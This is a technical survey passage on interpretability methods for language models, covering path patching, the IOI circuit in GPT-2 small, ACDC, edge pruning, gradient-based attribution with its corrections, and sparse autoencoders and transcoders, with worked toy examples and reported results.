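A path-patching effect shows that the sender influences the output through the chosen receiver on the tested prompt pairs, when the other routes are held at their clean values. It doesn't show what information passes along the connection or what the receiver does with it.

The choice of prompts determines which connections can show an effect. Given a prompt such as "The organization estimates that 50-", GPT-2 small continues with a number about 88% of the time. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupted the input of head 5.6 with random noise, this rate fell to 82.5%, and doing the same to head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. Replacing either head's input with one from a prompt containing a different number left the rate at about 88%. The researchers suspect that these heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, which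 is true of both prompts. Using a prompt with a different number therefore suits a study of how the model uses the number's value, but it would miss these heads in a study of why the model writes a number at all.

Averaging over many prompts can also merge several different circuits into one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traced IOI prompts individually and found that the circuits in GPT-2 depend strongly on the order of the names.

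Whether a path counts as direct also depends on which components are treated as separate units. Wang and colleagues freeze the other attention heads but recompute the MLPs, so a "direct" path from a head to the logits can run through several MLP layers. If the MLPs counted as separate units, part of the same influence would be indirect.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) backwards from the output. They corrupted the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by replacing "Mary" and both instances of "John" with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.

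Wang and colleagues began with the path from each head to the logits at the last token. Corrupting this path for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which they called name movers, caused large drops in the logit difference. These heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more strongly they write in the direction of its logit (correlation above 0.81). To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name's position by each head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. The same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logits of the names they attend to, and corrupting their paths raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers reduce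 the loss from confident mistakes.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Attention depends on the query, so they used the name movers' queries as the new receivers. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a large effect through these queries. Corrupting these paths made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues called these four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

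The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", and their output contains two signals, one identifying the repeated name and the other indicating where it first occurred. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences that reversed one signal and kept the other. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

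Since the S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", some other component has to carry information about its position to the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values found four heads that do this. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues called duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John". In the usual account, an induction head copies the token it attends to, but here its output serves as a pointer to a position. Wang and colleagues did not work out how it does this. Patching the induction heads' keys led to two previous-token heads, and patching the S-inhibition heads' keys added three weaker heads to the duplicate-token and induction classes.

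| Class | Heads | Role in IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | detect the repetition through the token after the first "John" |
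| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | mark the token after the first "John" with the name |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | affect the output mainly when the name movers are disabled |

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by disabling the three name movers and repeating the first round of path patching. They kept the eight heads whose effect on the damaged model was above 2%, an arbitrary cutoff. These heads don't share a mechanism. Only four behave much like ordinary name movers. Two others copy both names about equally, head 11.2 favours "John", and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively.

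The circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads. It includes each head only at certain token positions, so it covers 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other combination with its average over the three-name prompts, the circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. They report this as 87% faithfulness.

Faithfulness alone is a weak test, however. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model:

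incompleteness = |LD(circuit without K) − LD(model without K)|.

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, this should be small for every K. For the 26-head circuit it was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, while the 13-head circuit did clearly worse. Searching for the worst sets gave values as high as 3.09 for the larger circuit, most of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. They also checked that no head was superfluous. For each head, they found a set of other heads whose removal made that head matter, in some cases by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

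The faithfulness score has two further limits. It compares averages, so prompts on which the circuit is too strong can cancel out prompts on which it is too weak, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out. It is also measured with all the MLPs working normally. Disabling any single MLP after the first had little effect, but disabling all of them except the first changed the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes only the attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs open.

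The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small preferred "John" on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the originals. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

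### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Tracing the IOI circuit took many rounds of patching, with a human deciding what to patch next. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates the search with the ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) algorithm. ACDC treats the model as a graph in which each edge connects a sender to one input of a receiver. In GPT-2 small, every head has three inputs, and every MLP and the final output have one each. Each input can receive edges from the embedding and all earlier components, which gives 32,491 edges in total when token positions are merged.

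ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each receiver it tries removing one incoming edge, which means replacing the value on that edge with the one from the corrupted run. It then measures the KL divergence D between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining graph. The edge stays out if

D(without the edge) − D(with the edge) < τ,

and goes back in otherwise. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher value usually gives a smaller circuit. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which the earlier manual study had also found. The manual IOI circuit, translated into the same kind of graph, has 1,041.

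Testing edges one at a time is a greedy strategy, and it can fail when routes overlap. In the toy model, with τ = 0.6 and the distance of y from 1 in place of D, the result depends on which edge ACDC tests first. If it starts with the edge from B to the output, y doesn't change, so ACDC removes that edge. Removing the edge from A to the output would then lower y by 1, so ACDC keeps it. In the opposite order, removing A's edge lowers y by 0.5, which is below the threshold, and removing B's edge lowers it by another 0.5. ACDC therefore removes both edges, and y falls to 0. With τ = 0.5 or lower, ACDC keeps A's edge and removes B's in either order. In real models, the order of testing changed the results in one of the paper's experiments.

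ACDC's results depend heavily on the choice of metric and replacement value. The ACDC paper scores the method by how well it separates the edges of manually found circuits from all other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence and corrupted prompts. Switching the metric to the logit difference reduced the score to 0.589, and keeping KL divergence but replacing removed values with zeros reduced it to 0.539. However, zeros worked perfectly on two small transformers compiled from known programs, where corrupted prompts did poorly.

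ACDC also tends to miss the negative name movers. Removing them raises the logit difference, so when ACDC uses that metric, their removal counts as an improvement and ACDC prunes them at any positive threshold. With KL divergence, ACDC found them only at very small thresholds.

The manual circuits are an imperfect reference, since people may have included unnecessary edges and missed important ones. The IOI circuit is also a poor test for AI agents that search for circuits, because an agent that reports the right heads may have memorized them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of heads and refers to published work on it.

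### Edge pruning: learning which edges to keep

ACDC has to run the whole set of prompts again for every edge it tests, which becomes very slow for large models. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead learn which edges to keep, all at the same time. Each edge from sender j to receiver i gets a mask z_ji between 0 and 1, and the receiver reads

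input_i = sum over j of [z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j],

where y_j is the sender's output in the current run and ỹ_j its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, and a mask of 0 replaces its value with the corrupted one. The model's own weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the KL divergence from the full model low, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges toward a target. Afterwards, a cutoff turns every mask into 0 or 1. Since every receiver now reads a different mixture, the program has to store each component's output separately instead of keeping one running sum, which takes more memory.

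Bhaskar and colleagues compared the method with ACDC and with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to score all edges at once. They used IOI prompts from 30 templates, removed about 96.6% of the edges with each method, and ran everything on one H100 GPU.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | |
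| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so at this size only edge pruning found a circuit that did better than chance. ACDC needed a circuit with 2.65 times as many edges, roughly 1,040 instead of 390, to match the faithfulness of edge pruning. The advantage was much smaller on the pronoun task and on IOI prompts from a single template, where testing edges separately seems to be good enough. Edge pruning's running time hardly grew with more prompts because the number of training steps was fixed.

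A faithful circuit need not be the only one. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the training from 12 random starting points, the circuits were about equally faithful, but pairs typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges.

They also applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights and about 3.87 million edges, on the task of judging whether expressions such as "(True and False) or True" are true. When the prompt gave an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges (by coincidence the size of the manual IOI circuit) reached 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% and 91.25% of prompts, respectively, so some of their errors were different, and the accuracies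 slightly overstate how closely the circuits match the model.

The two circuits share 653 edges, which suggests that the model handles both kinds of prompt partly in the same way. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 processors. Interpreting the circuits was harder than finding them, and Bhaskar and colleagues describe only one small fragment. A head in layer 8 attends from "and" or "or" to the token before it, and a head in layer 10 attends from the value after the operator to the operator and reads what the first head wrote there. They suggest that the two heads together compute the value of the expression, but they have not yet tested this by intervening on them.

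## Attribution: dividing the output among components, exactly or by gradients

Patching and most circuit searches rerun the model for every change they test. Attribution methods instead use the values from one or two runs to give every component a share of the output. Direct logit attribution does this exactly but counts only direct effects. Gradient methods also cover indirect effects, but they only estimate what a patch would do.

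### Direct logit attribution

The final residual vector is a sum with one vector per component, and the unembedding is linear. Apart from normalisation, the logit difference is therefore a sum as well. Let w_c be the vector that component c (or the embedding) adds at the last token, and σ the number by which the final normalisation divides. Let u be the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", with the fixed parts of the normalisation folded in. Then

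logit difference = sum over c of (u · w_c)/σ + constant,

and each term in the sum is the direct logit attribution of one component.

The sum is exact if σ comes from the same run. Suppose three components have u · w_c equal to 6, 3 and −1, and σ is 2. Their attributions are 3, 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to a logit difference of 4. If removing the first component lowers σ to 1.6, the logit difference becomes 2/1.6 = 1.25, a fall of 2.75 rather than the 3 attributed to that component. An attribution measures how much a component contributed to the output in this run, which is slightly different from the effect of removing it.

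Indirect effects cause a much larger gap. In the toy model, the direct attributions before the cap are 2 for A and 0.5 for B, but corrupting A removes all 2.5 because B reads from A.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) notes that direct effects take little compute to measure for every component but miss components that affect the prediction only through other components. Anything a component writes at an earlier token position has a direct effect of exactly zero, since the prediction is read from the last position. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the duplicate-token heads write at the second "John", so their direct effect there is zero no matter how much the answer depends on them.

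However, computing a direct attribution removes nothing from the model, so backup heads have no missing head to compensate for. The name movers stand out clearly by this measure.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

To include indirect effects without running every patch, one can treat the output metric as a function M(a) of a single component's output a, with all later layers computing as usual. Patching replaces a with a + δ, where δ is the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts. The exact effect and its first-order Taylor approximation are

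M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ.

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which the metric changes as each number in a changes. Multiplying it by δ assumes that this rate stays the same up to the patched value. Neel Nanda proposed the estimate for language models in 2022 under the name attribution patching. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) traces the idea to older methods that multiply each input by its gradient to explain which inputs a neural network relied on.

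Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients in training, gives the gradient for every component in a single backward pass. A prompt pair therefore needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the model has. Exact patching needs another run for each component, so patching individual neurons can require a very large number of runs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron values to patch for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that computing the score takes one line of code once the activations and gradients are stored.

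In the toy model, b is a/4, so y = min(1, 1.25a). The slope is 1.25 when a is below 0.8 and 0 when a is above 0.8, because y is capped at 1. In the clean run a is 2, and in the corrupted run it is 0.

| Estimate for A | Slope used | Estimated change in y | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, slope at the clean run | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Denoising, slope at the corrupted run | 1.25 | +2.5 | +1 |
| Denoising, average slope along the path | 0.5 | +1 | +1 |

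At the clean run, a small change in A makes no difference, so the estimate misses A's effect completely. At the corrupted run, the estimate is 2.5 times too large because it doesn't account for the cap.

The last row uses integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. This method averages the gradient along the straight line between the two values, then multiplies the average by δ. The slope is 1.25 for the first 40% of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the result is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Adding up the slope along a path always gives the total change, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

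In practice we can sample the path at only a finite number of points. With four points (a = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) the estimate in the toy model is 0.625, and with eight it is 0.94. Compute is a bigger problem in a transformer, because moving one component at a time along its own path takes several forward and backward passes per component, whereas an exact patch takes a single forward pass. Integrated gradients save time only if all components move along one path together.

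### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with a large patching effect but a small attribution score. They identified two common causes of this mismatch and built a corrected method, AtP*, with a fix for each.

The first cause is saturation, as with the cap in the toy model. In a transformer it often occurs in the attention softmax. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and on the clean input one token's attention score exceeds the other's by 8. That token's attention weight is then 0.9997, where the softmax is almost flat. If a patched query makes the two scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a drop of less than 0.003.

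AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly from the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the remaining layers:

estimate = (patched attention weights − clean attention weights) · ∇M(attention weights).

For all queries and keys together, this adds less computation than two forward passes. It accounted for most of AtP*'s improvement on attention heads in a test on Pythia-12B with a pair of prompts about cities and their countries.

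The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% changes it to −0.99 and the total to 0.01, which makes the component look ten times less important.

To counter this cancellation, AtP* runs the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. When the blocked layer carries most of the indirect effect, the cancellation disappears and the component's score is no longer close to zero. The benefit shrinks when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

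### From components to edges

A circuit also needs scores for connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of corrupting the edge from sender u to receiver v as

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L,

where z_u and z′_u are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, and ∇_v L is the gradient of a loss L with respect to the receiver's input. The same three passes score all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small.

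By the chain rule, the scores of a component's outgoing edges add up exactly to its attribution-patching score. At the corrupted run of the toy model, A's edge to the output scores 2 and its edge to B scores 0.5, which add up to the 2.5 in the table above. The true effects of separate paths don't add up like this, so the exact sum comes from the linear approximation and doesn't show whether the model is linear.

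EAP also inherits the saturation problem. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with integrated gradients to make EAP-IG:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) × sum over k = 1 to m of ∇_v L at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′).

Here z and z′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The model can run on an average of the embeddings of "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", even though no actual sentence lies halfway between them. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, so the method takes about five times as many backward passes as EAP.

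Blending the prompts also makes it possible to use KL divergence from the model's clean prediction as the loss. On the clean run, this divergence is 0, its minimum, so the gradient is zero and plain EAP gives every edge a score of 0. At the blended inputs, the gradient is not zero. *Beyond Patching* points out that researchers often judge circuits by KL divergence too, so EAP-IG can score edges by the same quantity.

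EAP-IG moves all components together, so its scores don't mean the same thing as the effects of single patches. If a rises linearly as the input moves from corrupted to clean, the toy model is below the cap for 40% of the path. A's direct edge then scores 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, and its edge to B scores 2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2. These scores add up to the true total effect of 1 and are a reasonable way to divide a joint effect, but neither matches the effect of any single patch, since path patching gave only effects of 0, 0.5 or 1 for these routes.

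Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI, Greater-Than and naming the country of a given capital city. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and more faithful on many tasks. Both methods' circuits overlapped heavily with those found by patching, so a circuit can contain mostly the right components and still not work. Circuits built from exact patching scores were sometimes better than both, though exact patching also scores each edge separately. Méloux and colleagues documented in 2026 that EAP-IG's results can change with the prompts and settings.

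### RelP: replacing the gradient

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, start from the problem that gradients become noisy in deep networks with many non-linear steps. They keep the form of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output backwards through the network by a fixed rule for each kind of layer. Several of these rules treat one part of a calculation as a constant:

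- In normalisation, the divisor keeps its value from the current run.
- In an attention head, the attention weights stay fixed.
- In an activation function of the form x · g(x), the factor g(x) stays fixed.

For an activation function, this means using the ratio of output to input instead of the local slope. In the clean run, the toy model's cap turns 2.5 into 1, a ratio of 0.4, so the estimate for noising A is −2 × 1.25 × 0.4 = −1. This is correct because the corrupted value is 0 and the ratio describes a straight line from zero. If the corrupted prompt gave a = 0.8 instead, y would stay at 1, but the estimated change would be −0.6.

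On 100 IOI prompt pairs, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how well each method's scores correlate with exact patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching, which is no better than chance, and 0.956 for RelP. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching. However, correlation doesn't test the size of the estimates, since scores that were all ten times too large would still have a correlation of 1.

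The gains were smaller for attention outputs, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that attention may need more carefully chosen rules. Holding the attention weights fixed blocks any effect that passes through a head's queries or keys. In IOI, for example, the S-inhibition heads act largely through the name movers' queries. The rules also have to suit each architecture, whereas ordinary gradients work for any differentiable model.

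### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ask how large the error of an attribution score is and how much of it one can compute. Continuing the Taylor expansion by one term gives

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's output. The term δᵀHδ measures how much the slope changes in the direction of the patch.

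Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, so a correction computed from the patched component alone cannot capture it. For a neuron with activation function f and input z, this local correction would be ½ f″(z)δ². Zhang and Wang found that, across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

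#### Computing the correction

A full Hessian would be far too large to store, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient g, keeping the record of how the program computed it.
2. Differentiate the single number g · δ with a second backward pass. The result is Hδ.
3. Take the dot product with δ, halve it, and add it to the original estimate.

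On GPT-2 small this took 1.1 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.4 seconds for attribution patching.

The speed depends on handling all components in the same two backward passes, which Zhang and Wang describe doing. With two components, the correction for the first then becomes ½(δ₁ᵀH₁₁δ₁ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂). The second term comes from changing both components together, so it is absent when only the first is patched. Removing that term requires a separate product for each component, which takes more computation than patching them.

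From the same quantities, Zhang and Wang define a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|).

A value near 0 means the correction is small compared with the estimate, while a value near 1 means it could double the estimate or cancel it. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so the score is better at ruling out large errors than at identifying them.

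Zhang and Wang propose using R to decide which components to correct, and report that correcting only the flagged ones can give 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. But R already contains the correction term, so computing R also provides a one-step correction for every component with no extra computation. Selecting components therefore saves computation mainly when each correction takes several steps.

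The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and computes a new gradient and curvature at the start of each. If L bounds how fast the curvature changes along the path, the remaining error is at most L|δ|³/(6K²), so doubling K cuts this bound to a quarter.

#### Results from 124 million to 9 billion weights

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates for attention heads with exact patching. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In this comparison, integrated gradients use a separate path for each head.

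| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
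| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The correction works very well for IOI in most of these models but much less well for facts. In Gemma-2-9B, it removes only about 4 of the 61 percentage points. In Pythia-410M on IOI, the patch is so large that a single quadratic step overshoots and more than doubles the error, while five steps reduce the error below its original value.

Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. Integrated gradients along a separate path for each head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on IOI in Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35.

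The estimates improved more for the typical head than for the most important ones. Across all heads, the one-step correction lowered the median error from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for Zhang and Wang's own implementation of AtP*, and 1.0% for the one-step correction.

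Better estimates can change which heads a researcher includes in a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest effect on IOI, at 0.765. Attribution patching gave an estimate of only 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, recovering about 39% of the missing effect. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, while the original IOI study classed it as a previous-token head. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed, so the correction matters mainly for heads near the cutoff.

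#### Where the function has a kink

The error bound assumes that the curvature changes gradually along the path. GELU and SiLU, the usual activation functions in these models, are smooth, and so is softmax. When Zhang and Wang estimated L from measurements along the path, the bound held for 82% of the cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The exceptions in GPT-2 clustered in the first layer.

The toy model's cap violates this assumption. Because y is linear on both sides of the kink, its second derivative is 0 at both the clean and the corrupted run, so the correction is 0 and the estimates stay at 0 and 2.5. At the corrupted run, R is also 0, so an estimate that is 2.5 times too large looks perfectly reliable. At the clean run, Zhang and Wang's convention of treating R as infinite when the estimate is zero would at least flag the component. Taking more steps eventually helps, because some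 of them start on the other side of the kink, but the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink as fast as 1/K².

### What a score establishes before a patch confirms it

An attribution-patching score measures how fast the output starts to change as a component's value moves toward its value on the other prompt. Whether the component is necessary or sufficient for the answer depends on what happens as the value moves the rest of the way. A high score is therefore a good reason to try the patch, but a low score is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter.

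Kramár and colleagues use attribution as this kind of filter. They sort components by the size of their scores and patch them exactly, starting with the largest. Patching soon reveals a score that is too high, such as the 2.5 for A, but a component with a score of 0 comes last and may never be patched. In their tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, this procedure found the most important components with far fewer runs than patching in random order. The tests measured how well the scores ranked components, so they don't show that the sizes of the scores were right.

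Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the low-scoring components, to limit the risk of missing an important one. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect of any low-scoring component. The calculation assumes that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of the effects of patching its members separately.

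Exact patches can also improve the scores of unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They patched a small sample of neurons covering the whole range of scores, took the median error, and added it to every unpatched neuron's score. They used the rest of their 256 patches per layer on the neurons with the highest scores. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the highest-scoring neurons.

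When Zhang and colleagues estimated the shift from only the highest-scoring neurons, the error rose in eight of nine settings, because these neurons were not typical of the rest. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction mainly helps when the sizes of smaller effects matter.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit. In the toy model, an accurate score for noising B is 0, but B supplies all the remaining output once A's direct connection is removed.

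## Sparse dictionary learning: features, transcoders and attribution graphs

Patching, circuit search and attribution can show that a head or an MLP layer affected a prediction, but not which part of its output did so. That output may contain many features at once, which sparse dictionary learning tries to find automatically. A second, much wider network learns to rewrite the model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then trace causes through these directions instead of whole components.

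### Why heads and neurons may be the wrong units

Superposition probably makes many neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, argue that attention heads are polysemantic too. For example, the heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also handle acronyms, copying and greater-than comparisons. One function can also be split between heads. In Pythia-160M, the team isolated an induction mechanism that predicts the word "you" and found it divided almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7. Patching either head would change only part of the mechanism, along with whatever else that head does.

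### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from one place in a model, such as the residual stream at layer 12. It takes an activation vector x and computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder W_enc turns x into a list z of feature activations, and f sets most of them to zero. The decoder W_dec rebuilds x as x̂. Each column d_j of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is the sum of z_j d_j over the active features, plus a constant. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 features, 32 times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Depending on the setting, 80 to 320 of them are active per token.

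In its standard form, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of all z_j).

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises large activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The second term is needed because a large dictionary allows many ways to write the same vector. For example, if d₁, d₂ and d₃ have equal length and are 120 degrees apart, they sum to zero, so d₁ also equals 1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.5d₃. Both versions are exact, but the activations sum to 1 in the first and 2.5 in the second, so training favours the first. The method assumes that the model itself uses few features at a time, and the loss does not test this assumption.

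Newer designs control sparsity differently. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set activations below it to zero.

Training produces features without labels. To label one, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the tokens whose logits it raises. Language models can automate this. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model then used the description to guess which of 100 new texts activated the feature, and its accuracy was the feature's interpretability score.

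A good label describes when a feature is active, but the model may not use the feature for anything. Researchers test this by changing the activation from z_j to a new value z′_j and running the rest of the model on

x + (z′_j − z_j) d_j.

Setting z′_j to 0 ablates the feature. Raising it or making it negative steers the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses such ablations to check its labels.

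### What the dictionary leaves out

The steering formula starts from the real activation x rather than the reconstruction x̂, so it keeps the error x − x̂, the part of x that the dictionary failed to capture. To see why this matters in the toy model, suppose one feature accounts for 1.7 of the 2 that A writes in the clean run, and the remaining 0.3 is error.

| Removed | a | b | y | Change in y |
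|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Feature | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.375 | falls by 0.625 |
| Error | 1.7 | 0.425 | 1 | none |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | falls by 1 |

Removing the error alone changes nothing, but if the researcher had left it out from the start, removing the feature would have lowered y by 1 instead of 0.625. The feature would then have seemed solely responsible for the output. Keeping the error as a separate term gives the correct result for the feature and shows how much of A's output is still unexplained.

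### Sparse feature circuits

In 2024, Marks and colleagues built circuits out of SAE features. They trained SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and treated each feature and each error term as a node. They scored the nodes with gradient methods like those in the previous section, kept the high-scoring ones, and ablated the rest.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21 out of 1. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream also severely disrupted the model. The interpretable features therefore worked only in combination with a remainder that people could not interpret.

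Even so, the features were useful for editing. Marks and colleagues had a person pick out features irrelevant to a classifier's task, such as those for gender, and removed them so the classifier would rely less on that information.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

SAEs can describe the activations before and after an MLP layer, but not how the layer gets from one to the other. An earlier feature affects a later one through thousands of neurons, by an amount that depends on which other features are active. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the layer. It has the same form as an SAE, but learns to predict the layer's output from its input:

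a = f(W_enc x), MLP(x) ≈ W_dec a.

The non-linear step now happens inside the features, so everything between one feature's decoder and the next feature's encoder is linear as long as the attention weights and normalisation divisors stay fixed.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction for layer ℓ is

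ŷ_ℓ = sum over ℓ′ = 1 to ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a_ℓ′.

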